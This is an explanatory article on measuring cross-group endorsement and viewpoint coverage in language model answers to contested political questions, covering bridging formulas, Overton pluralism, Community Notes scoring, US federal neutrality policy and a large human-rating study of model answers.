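# Measuring cross-group endorsement and viewpoint coverage in model answers to contested questions

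## What are the two things being measured?

Many of the questions people ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are contested. Informed people disagree about them because of their values, so no single answer is correct. For example, whether to tax carbon emissions is a contested question, while whether the climate is changing is a factual one. Researchers have proposed two standards for judging a model's answers to contested questions. One is whether people on opposing sides approve of the answer, and the other is whether it sets out the range of reasonable views. Studies of the two standards often collect ratings that look alike, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

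Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked a sample of Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights (the Second Amendment to the US Constitution concerns the right to bear arms). Here is one invented reply to that question:

> People on both sides want fewer gun deaths, and few on either side want to disarm hunters or sell pistols to people with a record of violence. Both sides could start with safe storage and well-run background checks, even if they still disagree about how far the law should reach.

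And here is another:

> Some people want all gun laws to be stricter because they expect fewer guns to lead to fewer deaths. Some accept background checks but oppose bans on particular weapons. Some believe gun ownership is a right that the government may not restrict to improve safety. Others think enforcing existing laws matters more than passing new ones.

The first reply is an attempt at a bridging answer, which is meant to win approval from groups that otherwise disagree. The second is an attempt at an Overton answer, which is meant to set out all the reasonable views on a question. We can't tell from the wording alone whether the first reply succeeds, because that depends on how gun owners and gun control supporters react to it. The second can fail because of what it leaves out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct viewpoints among their participants, from a demand for stricter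 laws (held by about 61%) to a mixed position (about 5%), so a reply with four positions omits at least two.

### Where the two aims come from

The idea of bridging comes from work on social media and online deliberation. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) criticised the recommendation systems that decide which posts each user sees. Most large platforms favour posts that will probably hold a user's attention. Sensational and divisive posts do this well, so the ranking rewards the people who write them. Ovadya proposed rewarding content that gets positive reactions from diverse audiences, including on divisive topics. Given two articles about immigration, such a system would promote the one that helps opposing sides understand each other, even if the other would keep more people scrolling.

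Ovadya could already point to working systems based on similar ideas. Birdwatch, an experiment at Twitter, let users attach explanatory notes to tweets and took into account whether the people who found a note helpful seemed to come from different perspectives. Polis, a public consultation platform that the authorities in Taiwan have used, collects short statements from participants and lets them vote on each other's. Remesh, which the United Nations used in Libya, works similarly. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues summarise the common idea as endorsement by participants who otherwise hold opposing views, and they note that nobody had yet defined it with full rigour.

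In all of these systems, people write the items and the software only chooses among them, whereas a language model writes the item itself. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models, proposing that a model asked about a controversial issue should give the answer that wins the most approval from opposing groups while keeping their approval in balance. The paper argues that a mediator stays neutral to keep the trust of both parties, and that a widely used source of information needs the same trust. Giving each side's case equal space does not guarantee equal approval, because one side may distrust AI more than the other does, or may find that the model has picked weak arguments for its position.

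Part of the original goal is lost in the move from platforms to answers. The working paper *Bridging Systems* describes that goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides. A person's approval of one paragraph is a stand-in for this, and perhaps a poor one, because a bland paragraph might please everyone without teaching them anything about the other side. Ovadya was also suspicious of the word "neutrality", and argued that every rule for ranking content favours some people and some kinds of content. Stray and colleagues keep the word but tie it to how the opposing groups respond, so researchers can at least check it with a survey.

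The other aim takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) adapted the term to language models in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits them with the first formal definition. In their definition, an answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The Overton window W(x) of a question x is the set of all its reasonable answers. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if its output M(x) equals W(x).

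Under the roadmap's definition of "reasonable", a view can enter the window on either its evidence or its popularity, but the roadmap sets no figure for "significant". Poole-Dayan and colleagues count the mixed position on guns, at 5%, as a view, though a stricter reader of the definition might drop it. Sorensen and colleagues also allow restrictions from above, for example on grounds of safety, which somebody then has to define. The main danger, which they acknowledge, is that a badly drawn window leads the model to produce false balance, giving a weak position the same standing as a strong one. One remedy they mention is to state how much support or certainty each view has, though they add that the models of the time were bad at this.

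M(x) = W(x) means that an answer should contain every reasonable view and no unreasonable ones. Most later studies report coverage, a score that measures only whether the reasonable views are included.

The roadmap describes two further kinds of pluralism. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects whichever perspective someone specifies, such as that of a school of philosophy or a political movement. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each possible answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

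### From ratings to group scores

In human studies of either aim, researchers sort people into groups, ask the members of each group to rate an answer, and compute a score for each group, which is either its average rating or the share of its members who approve. Each answer therefore gets one score per group, such as 0.70 from supporters of stricter gun laws and 0.55 from opponents.

People can be sorted into groups in several ways. Stray and colleagues asked each participant a standard survey question on the issue, such as whether abortion should be legal, and used the replies to split them into "for" and "against" sides. On Remesh, the organisers usually fix the groups beforehand; Blair and colleagues give the example of Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. Polis uses an algorithm to group people who voted alike on each other's statements into opinion clusters, without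 asking them which side they are on. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used this method, so their six gun control viewpoints are six clusters of voters.

The ratings usually come on a 5-point scale. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues read the statement "I approve of this AI response" and chose one of five replies from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers converted these replies to scores from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement, in steps of 0.25. For ratings numbered 1 to 5, this means subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. If four people rate an answer 5, 4, 4 and 2, their scores are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and the group score is the average, about 0.69.

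This kind of average hides how a group divides. A group of ten scores 0.5 if everyone chooses the midpoint, and also if five strongly approve and five strongly disapprove, even though nobody approves in the first case and half do in the second. The conversion also treats the step from "disagree" to the midpoint as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" by convention, though no one has measured whether they are equal.

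What participants rate matters as much as the scale. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked, "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). This measures felt representation, which can in principle differ from approval. A gun owner may find her view accurately stated and still dislike an answer that gives three paragraphs to her opponents. In practice the difference may be small. Stray and colleagues had participants rate each answer on approval, bias, fairness, summary quality and inclusion of their own view, and the five ratings correlated strongly. They conclude that all five measure one underlying attitude. However, some of the agreement could come from people repeating their first impression, since each person rated one answer on all the statements in a row.

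The two measures use the group scores differently. For a bridging answer, researchers combine the opposed groups' scores into a single endorsement score, for instance by taking the lowest score or the product. For an Overton answer, they need a reference set of views to measure coverage against. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use the opinion clusters as this set. Each cluster stands for one view, which counts as covered if the cluster's average rating of the answer reaches 4. The number of views, and so the score, then depends on how many clusters the algorithm finds. Bridging studies also need groups, but two are enough, and researchers don't have to claim that those groups represent every reasonable position.

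Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. The model can act as a simulated rater, predicting the rating that a particular person would give. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it a participant's written opinion and some of that participant's ratings of other answers to the same question. The model can also do text matching, in which it compares two texts, without reference to any participant, and decides whether one contains what the other expresses. In an early example, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 how fully one model's answer covered the information in another's. These scores describe the overlap between two texts, unlike a survey participant's ratings, which describe that person's reactions.

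### Slant and opinion matching

Two other measures are also often labelled neutrality or pluralism. Perceived political slant is the more familiar. Westwood and colleagues (2025) showed people model answers and asked whether they favoured Democrats or Republicans. An answer with a slant near zero looks even-handed but can still fail on both cross-group endorsement and viewpoint coverage. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal to answer may have no slant, yet it need not win anyone's approval. A refusal also doesn't represent anyone's view.

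Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared slant with coverage directly, using the seven models and 15 questions that their study shared with Westwood and colleagues' study. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). With only seven data points, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't establish that covering more views makes a model look partisan. But it fits their explanation that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

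Opinion matching asks whether a model's own answers resemble those of a population. This is the roadmap's distributional pluralism, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the frequency of that answer among the humans in the reference context g. Suppose that a model argued for stricter gun laws in 61 of every 100 conversations, took the mixed position in 5, and divided the rest among the other four views in proportion to their support. It would match the participants of Poole-Dayan and colleagues perfectly, and yet every single user would hear only one view.

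Lake and colleagues found that after Meta's Llama 2 was trained to be a chat assistant, its answers became less varied across attempts but more inclusive within each one. They put 434 short controversial questions to the model before and after this training, which starts from a raw text predictor. The raw version mostly argued for "yes" or for "no", and its stance varied more between attempts. The chat version presented both sides far more often. GPT-4 sorted the answers, and "both" is a crude category that doesn't capture a third or fourth position, but the direction of the change is clear enough.

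A related method is to give models political questionnaires and infer their position from the answers. Stray and colleagues object that nobody has argued that either the zero point of such a test or the distribution of opinions in a population is neutral. The tests also rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, whereas users ask open-ended questions and get paragraphs back.

### Why the measurement matters now

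OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all reported neutrality tests of their own models. According to Stray and colleagues, the companies measured only slant between American liberals and conservatives, did not check the results against human raters, and did not rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "bias".

Governments have begun to ask for neutrality too. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not explain how a tester would recognise a neutral answer.

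The guidance that followed did not settle this. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which made compliance a term of new contracts and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias evaluations, and the memo's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. Such a test can show whether a model treats mirrored requests alike, but not whether either side approves of the answers or how many views they contain. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

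The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since retreated from part of the language. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reported that the GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026 would have prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments". According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the version that takes effect on October 19, 2026 mostly drops the "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. An Overton answer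 to the gun control question contains ideological content by design, and it is unclear from the reported clause whether a user who asked only for an opinion has solicited all six positions.

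## How are the ratings of opposed groups combined into one score?

Suppose supporters of stricter gun laws give an answer a group score of 0.70 and opponents give it 0.55. A second answer gets 0.90 from supporters and 0.45 from opponents. If the groups are equally large, the second answer has the higher average (0.675 against 0.625), but the first does better with the group that likes it least. To rank the two, a researcher has to decide how much extra approval from one side makes up for lost approval from the other. The common endorsement scores use different trade-offs, so they don't always rank the same answer first.

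### The minimum and the product

Remesh uses the lowest group score. If a₁ is the share of group 1 that approves of a statement, a₂ the share of group 2, and so on, the endorsement score is

min(a₁, a₂, …).

Under the minimum, the first gun control answer scores 0.55 and the second 0.45, so the first ranks higher. Extra approval from the group that approves more doesn't change the score. Even if every supporter approved of the second answer, it would still score 0.45. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, describe the minimum as conservative, since a statement scores highly only if both groups agree with it at high rates.

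Taking the minimum also gives a small group as much influence on the score as a large one. This suited Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, who ran a Remesh project in 2024 with more than 100 peacebuilders. The participants were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The organisers expected unequal numbers from each side and didn't want to turn people away to even them out. The project ended with a set of joint statements, each supported by at least 84% of the participants on every side. The participants already worked for peace, so the figure is weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general would support.

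The minimum works less well with many groups. If the organisers also divide people by age, gender and religiosity, a low figure in any one subgroup gives the statement a low score. That figure may be wrong, because participants can't vote on everything and Remesh predicts the missing votes. Even with complete votes, small groups produce low figures by chance. If ten separate groups of five people are drawn from populations in which 80% agree with a statement, the probability that at least one group shows agreement of 60% or less is about 95%.

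One alternative is to use the median group score instead of the lowest. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) measured how many people in each political group approved of none of the opinions an algorithm had selected. They took the median across groups, partly because a single very badly served group can dominate a worst-case measure. But with three groups, the median stays the same however badly the worst-served group fares, so it is unsuitable when the aim is to win over that group. Hafid and colleagues kept the minimum for measuring consensus.

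Polis multiplies the group scores:

a₁ · a₂ · …

It calls the result "group-aware consensus". The first gun control answer now scores 0.385 and the second 0.405, so their order is reversed. Because the score is a product, doubling approval in one group makes up for halving it in another. If nobody in one group approves of an answer, the score is zero, however high approval is in the other.

Polis adds one to the number of approvals and two to the number of votes in each rate before multiplying the rates. If all three voters in a cluster approve of a statement, its rate there is 4/5 instead of 1, which keeps it from ranking at the top because of a few early votes.

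The product of the groups' approval rates falls with every added group. Approval of 0.7 in each of two groups gives 0.49, and the same approval in each of five gives 0.17. Polis chooses the number of groups from the data, so people can use its scores to rank statements within a conversation, but not to compare how much common ground there was in different conversations.

With two groups, the minimum and the product often agree. Dong and colleagues report that they tracked each other closely in four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. So did a third score,

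a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

but it measures something else. A statement that everyone in both groups rejects gets the top score of 1. It therefore measures whether the groups respond alike, and an answer could do well on it by annoying everybody.

The same study offers evidence on whether an endorsement score rewards vagueness. Dong and colleagues scored each statement for ambiguity, meaning how far readers would disagree about what it permits, and found no significant association with the minimum in any of the four conversations. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because language models stood in for the readers. In the one area where the researchers checked the ambiguity scores against people, the correlation was only 0.48 across 20 policies. The result also doesn't rule out that the score rewards bland statements, since a statement can be both clear and bland.

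### Equal rates or equal numbers of approvers?

The minimum and the product also define evenly spread approval differently. Blair and colleagues show this with 100 voters split into groups of 70 and 30. If 60 voters approve of a statement, how should they be divided between the groups for the statement to count as the most bridging?

If the score is the minimum of the two groups' approval rates, the best spread is 42 approvers in the large group and 18 in the small one. Both groups then approve at a rate of 0.6, and any other spread pushes one rate below that. If the score is the product of the rates, the best spread is 30 and 30. The rates are then 3/7 in the large group and 1 in the small group, which gives a product of about 0.43, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the even rates.

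The minimum is based on what Blair and colleagues call proportionality, the idea that each group should supply approvers in proportion to its size. The product is based on what they call connectivity, which treats every pair of approvers from different groups as a connection across the divide. A statement with 42 approvers in one group and 18 in the other has 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs, while a statement with 30 in each has 900. For a fixed total of approvers, the number of pairs is highest when both groups supply the same number.

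The choice affects minorities. In the 30 and 30 spread, every member of the small group approves and most of the large group doesn't. Someone who cares about links between people might be happy with that, but a mediator who needs both sides to accept a text probably wouldn't be. If the groups are the same size, equal rates and equal numbers are the same, and this conflict disappears. The gun control answers at the start of this section show that the minimum and the product can still rank answers differently, because they penalize unevenness differently.

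Counting pairs only makes sense when each person either approves or doesn't. Studies of model answers often use average ratings instead. The formulas still produce a number from these averages, but it is no longer based on a count of approvers.

Blair and colleagues develop each idea into a formula that takes account of group size. For proportionality they use a family of averages called the p-mean. If w is the share of people who belong to group 1, the p-mean is

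(w · a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) · a₂ᵖ)^(1/p).

The number p sets how much uneven approval between the groups lowers the score. At p = 1 the score is the overall approval rate, and the spread between groups doesn't matter. As p falls, the lower rate counts for more, until at p = −∞ the score is the lower rate alone, which is Remesh's minimum. At p = 0, where the formula above would divide by zero, the score is a₁ʷ · a₂¹⁻ʷ. Blair and colleagues rule out values above 1 because such values reward uneven approval.

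For connectivity they propose pairwise disagreement:

4w(1 − w) · a₁a₂.

This score is the product of two shares, multiplied by 4 so that the highest possible score is 1. Each share is the number of approvers in one group divided by the whole population. Here are the scores for the two ways of splitting 60 approvers between the groups.

| Rule | 42 and 18 approvers | 30 and 30 approvers |
|---|---|---|
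| Overall approval (p = 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| p-mean with p = 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Minimum (p = −∞) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.30 | 0.36 |

As long as the groups stay fixed, pairwise disagreement ranks statements exactly as the product does, because 4w(1 − w) is the same for every statement. The two measures behave differently when the groups change. Suppose again that a statement has 30 approvers in each group, but the 100 voters now divide 50 to 50. The 40 people who disapprove were all in the larger group before, and now there are 20 in each. The product falls from 0.43 to 0.36, although each group has as many approvers as before, while pairwise disagreement is 0.36 both times.

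Blair and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how disapproval should count. Disapproval from both sides might look worse than disapproval from one, because it is more widespread. But according to some work on voting, a large, united group of unhappy people should be able to block a proposal. They leave the question open and use a formula that ignores which side the disapprovers are on.

### Dividing people in more than one way

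All these rules require assigning people to groups, and the right grouping may depend on which disagreement the researcher has in mind. People who agree about gun control may disagree about the police, so a text may unite them on the first topic and divide them on the second. Blair and colleagues object that Polis and Remesh each divide people in only one way, which can miss other divisions that matter.

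Scores based on a single division of participants can also be sensitive to how the groups are formed. Blair and colleagues recomputed the Polis scores for a conversation with 371 comments. When they used the clusters Polis had found, they reproduced its scores almost exactly. They then formed the clusters themselves, following Polis's method as closely as they could, but grouping everyone once at the end instead of updating the clusters as votes arrived. The two rankings of comments were still similar (a rank correlation of 0.93), but at least one comment's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

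Their remedy is to let every statement divide the participants in turn. To score statement x, take another statement y and split people into those who approve of y and those who don't. Work out how well x does with each side and combine the two rates, using the minimum, pairwise disagreement or some other rule. Then repeat this for all the statements and average the results. In symbols,

B(x) = (1/m) · Σ b(x; y),

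where m is the number of statements, the sum runs over every statement y, and b(x; y) is the score of x on the split that y produces.

They illustrate the method with six voters and two statements, x and y. Voters 1 to 4 approve of x, voters 1 and 5 approve of y, and voter 6 approves of neither.

The score for x combines its approval rates among voters who approve of y and voters who disapprove of y. Of the two voters who approve of y, one (voter 1) also approves of x, a rate of 1/2. Of the four who disapprove of y, three approve of x, a rate of 3/4. The minimum of the two rates is 1/2 and their product is 3/8.

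Scoring y means splitting the voters by their view of x. One of the four voters who approve of x also approves of y, a rate of 1/4. One of the two who disapprove of x approves of y, a rate of 1/2. The minimum of the two rates is 1/4 and their product is 1/8, so x is the more bridging statement under both rules.

The formula also splits people by whether they approve of the statement being scored. Only one of the two groups approves of it, so this split adds zero under both rules. The final minimum-based scores are therefore 1/4 for x and 1/8 for y.

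The pairwise disagreement score for x is the sum, over every pair of people who approve of x, of the share of all statements on which the two vote differently. The sum is then scaled. Computing it doesn't require anyone to define groups. In the example, voter 1 disagrees about y with voters 2, 3 and 4, so x has three pairs of approvers who disagree on another statement. Statement y has one such pair, because its only approvers, voters 1 and 5, disagree about x.

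Why average over splits, and not combine them in some other way? Blair and colleagues prove that it is the only method that meets three conditions:

- If researchers score a statement against two separate batches of statements, its score against the combined batch is the average of the two, with each batch counting according to its size.
- The score doesn't depend on who the voters are, so swapping their names changes nothing.
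- If every voter is copied the same number of times, the scores stay the same.

The last two conditions are hard to dispute. The first has the most influence on the score, and it has a drawback. Every statement counts equally, so if ten participants submit nearly the same comment about police funding, that division counts ten times. Blair and colleagues reply that contentious issues attract more comments anyway and that moderators can remove irrelevant ones. They also suggest giving less weight to platitudes, which human moderators or a language model would identify. The score would then depend again on someone's judgment about which divisions matter.

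The method also can't distinguish a population with two solid blocs from one with many scattered opinions, as the researchers acknowledge. This makes it less useful for judging whether an answer bridges two opposed camps.

The method also needs each person to have voted on several items. In the study of model answers by Stray and colleagues, each participant read only one answer per issue, so the people who rated an answer on abortion can't be divided by their reactions to a second one. Votes on participants' statements, like those Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected, could provide a way to divide raters.

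### How the formulas behave on real votes

Blair and colleagues first compared the rules on surveys from two French presidential elections, in which voters marked every candidate they approved of. The 2002 survey covered 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 survey covered 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. They compared the p-mean with p = −∞, which is the minimum averaged over splits, to averaged pairwise disagreement and to the Polis product on clusters.

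In 2002, Lionel Jospin ranked first under pairwise disagreement, with 40% approval. Jean-Pierre Chevènement ranked first under the other two rules, with only 30% approval but with approvers who differed more from one another. A top score therefore means only that the other candidates scored lower on the same formula, not that most people approve.

In 2007, the minimum and pairwise disagreement both ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, first. The Polis product ranked him 11th out of 12 and ranked Arlette Laguiller first, whose support was more concentrated. Bayrou had more approvers than Laguiller, and his approvers disagreed with each other more about the remaining candidates. Blair and colleagues attribute his low rank to the clustering, which happened to divide voters in a way that hurt him.

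The researchers judged each winner by its approval rate and by how much its approvers disagreed about other candidates. These criteria are not fully independent of pairwise disagreement, which, when averaged over all splits, equals the approval rate squared times the disagreement among approvers. Pairwise disagreement was therefore bound to pass this comparison, because it can never choose a candidate that scores lower than another on both criteria.

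Squaring the approval rate also gives popularity a lot of weight. Disagreement among approvers in the 2002 survey ranged only from about 0.22 to 0.30, too little to offset a ten-point lead in approval. Blair and colleagues list ranks for five of the 2002 candidates, and pairwise disagreement puts these five in the same order as their approval rates. They also propose a "harmonic" version that multiplies by the approval rate only once, which gives more weight to who the approvers are.

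The rules differed most clearly when votes were missing. Participants on a platform like Polis see only some of the comments. In the Polis datasets that the researchers consulted, the median conversation had only 15.5% of all possible votes. To imitate this, they randomly deleted votes from the French surveys, keeping between 5% and 95%. They ran each setting 20 times and compared each resulting ranking with the one from the complete data.

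The rankings under pairwise disagreement and the minimum stayed close to the originals, but the Polis ranking got noticeably worse once fewer than half the votes remained. The researchers then imitated the way Polis chooses which comments to show. When few votes remained, the Polis ranking correlated negatively with its complete-data ranking in both elections, meaning it tended to reverse the order of the candidates.

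Other values of p made little difference to the stability of the full ranking. Pairwise disagreement was the most reliable rule overall for finding the top candidate. The minimum was about as good in 2007, but in 2002 it did no better than the Polis product.

The test compared each rule's ranking with the same rule's complete-data ranking, so it measures only stability. A formula that always listed the candidates alphabetically would have passed perfectly. Stability still matters because a platform with 15% of its votes can hardly rely on a score that needs half of them.

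The paper also proves that the averaged scores become accurate with enough voters. But for a conversation with 54 comments and 15.7% of the votes, the formula requires more than a billion participants to keep the error in a pairwise disagreement score below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The researchers say that these are worst-case figures, and the evidence that the scores work in practice comes from the simulations.

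A conversation of that size really took place, about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters. Each rule picked a different comment as the most bridging:

- The minimum chose a comment that businesses shouldn't be able to pay less than a livable wage (63% approval).
- The Polis product chose a worry that customers would face higher prices and go out less (59%).
- Pairwise disagreement chose the view that the measure was a good if imperfect start on income inequality (72%).

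Nobody knows the "right" answer here, and Blair and colleagues present the case only as a description. But if an organiser published the top comment as common ground, the choice of formula would determine whether that comment was an argument for the policy or a complaint about its effects.

### Maximum equal approval

The rules so far score each text. Stray and colleagues instead define which of all possible answers to a prompt should win. They call it the answer with maximum equal approval, and finding it takes two steps.

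The first step discards every answer for which some alternative scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where moving from one answer to another always lowers one side's score. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores.

Here is an invented set of answers to the gun control question.

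| Answer | Supporters of stricter laws | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | Yes |
| C | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 | Yes |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |
| E | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.30 | Yes |

Answer D has no gap, but both sides prefer B and C to it, so it is eliminated at the first step. Answer C then wins. Without the first step, the winner would be D, or an even worse answer that both sides rated at 0.10. A developer who tracked only the gap could close it by making the answer worse for whichever side liked it more.

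This can happen with real models too. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the default answers of xAI's Grok had an average gap of only 0.01 but reached the frontier on 5% of issues. The average gap was so small partly because Grok's answers pleased liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others, and these differences cancelled out.

If the answer with maximum equal approval is on the frontier, it also has the highest possible minimum. Suppose it gets exactly 0.65 from both sides. Any answer with a higher minimum would have to score above 0.65 with both, and then the first answer would not be on the frontier. Stray and colleagues argue that such a point should exist in theory, because small changes of wording can shift approval a little at a time. If it does, minimising the difference, minimising the ratio and maximising the minimum would all lead to the same answer.

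But researchers can test only a handful of answers, so the three versions may pick different ones. Suppose only two answers are on the frontier, one with scores of 0.60 and 0.62 and the other with 0.85 and 0.61. The smallest-gap rule picks the first, while the minimum picks the second. A mediator would seem to have little reason to prefer the first, since the second raises one side's score by 0.25 and lowers the other's by only 0.01. Stray and colleagues used the smallest gap for their main results and found that the other versions made little difference in their data.

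The frontier consists of the best answers among those tested, so a new answer can displace an old one even if nobody's opinion of the old one has changed. The minimum and the product of a fixed set of group scores don't depend on which other answers were tested. A claim that a model "reached maximum equal approval" therefore needs to come with a list of the alternatives tested.

Stray and colleagues defend equal approval from both sides as a natural starting point, but they allow that approval could instead be proportional to the number of people on each side. If 80% of the public held one view, equal approval would give each person in the minority far more influence over the winning answer than each person in the majority. They see this extra influence as a useful protection, since minorities often have less power.

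### Scoring without groups

Community Notes on X (formerly Birdwatch on Twitter) uses helpfulness ratings, not a list of groups, to work out which raters tend to disagree.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ reflects how generous the rater is in general. The last term captures viewpoint, using a number fᵤ for each rater and fₙ for each note. It raises the predicted rating when the two numbers have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The endorsement score is iₙ, the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for the raters' generosity and viewpoints. The software fits all these numbers to the ratings together, with a penalty for extreme values.

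In an invented example, the baseline and the raters' generosity are zero, and raters have a viewpoint of +1 on one side and −1 on the other. One note has iₙ = 0.45 and fₙ = 0, so the model predicts a rating of 0.45 from every rater. Another has iₙ = 0.35 and fₙ = 0.35, so the model predicts 0.70 from one side and 0 from the other. If 90% of the raters are on the side that likes it, the second note has the higher average rating, 0.63 against 0.45, but the first has the higher endorsement score. Under the original rules, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40 to count as helpful, so only the first would have qualified.

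The model learns whichever viewpoints best account for the differences in how people vote (*Rescuing Counterspeech*, 2024), so nobody has to decide in advance that the relevant sides are liberals and conservatives. However, it needs a large amount of overlapping data. The first version used 124,241 ratings by 3,261 raters, about 38 each. If each person in a survey rates one answer per issue, the model has very little data from which to learn anyone's viewpoint.

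Konya and colleagues used this method alongside the minimum to keep statements that crossed the main divide but had a low predicted score in one demographic subgroup. They kept every statement that either passed the minimum test or had both a high iₛ (their name for iₙ) and a viewpoint number near zero. *Bridging Systems* similarly recommends relying on a broad set of measures, because the idea of bridging is imprecise and any single formula for it is open to dispute.

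X has since added safeguards. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the system now requires a note's viewpoint number to be between −0.5 and 0.5 and sets minimum levels of net helpful ratings. It also runs separate models for particular topics and groups of users. Each model still places people along a single line. If raters also disagree along a second, largely unrelated line, a note could win approval from both ends of the first and still divide people along the second.

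## Which answers do people on opposite sides approve of?

Stray and colleagues tested their rule of maximum equal approval on 20 issues that divide Americans, from abortion and gun control to school vouchers and universal basic income. Of the eight types of answer, the balanced answer, which gives each side's case in equal space, did best. On average, both sides rated it only a little lower than an answer that argued for their own position alone. That average is reliable because the study had 7,434 participants, but the results for any single issue are much less reliable. The scores are not percentages of people who approve, though they are easy to misread that way.

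### How the study worked

The researchers searched archives of American opinion polls for frequently used questions that would divide people on each issue. On guns, pollsters had asked in 14 surveys whether people favoured stricter laws, and in 39 whether it was more important to protect gun ownership or to control it. The researchers adapted the second question because its two options were more clearly distinct. They also labelled one side of each question conservative and the other liberal so that they could average across issues. Below, "conservatives" means people who took the conservative side of an issue, whatever they call themselves, and "liberals" means those who took the liberal side.

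The researchers took all but one of the 200 prompts from Reddit, lightly editing the posts and turning some comments into questions. They wrote the other one themselves because they couldn't find a neutral question about school vouchers. Each issue had ten prompts, two at each of five levels from strongly for to strongly against the policy. One neutral prompt was "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" A more charged one was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

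Each prompt received eight answers of about 150 words, for 1,600 in total. Five were default answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. All five companies have since released newer models, so the comparison between companies is already out of date. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side, with instructions to state claims as facts and not attribute them to supporters. It then condensed the two arguments into the balanced answer, which has an opening paragraph, one paragraph for each side, and a closing paragraph about the trade-offs. The two middle paragraphs had to be the same length, and each side went first in half of the balanced answers.

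The researchers recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and randomly assigned each of them four issues. For each issue, participants stated their own position. They then read one prompt with one of its answers, without knowing which model had written it, and rated the answer. The dataset, PARETO, contains 29,736 ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response", along with ratings of six other statements.

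### The balanced answer and its rivals

The table gives the average approval scores over all 20 issues. It also shows the number of issues on which each type of answer reached the Pareto frontier, and the number it won by having the smallest gap on the frontier.

| Answer | Conservatives | Liberals | Issues on the frontier | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
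| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
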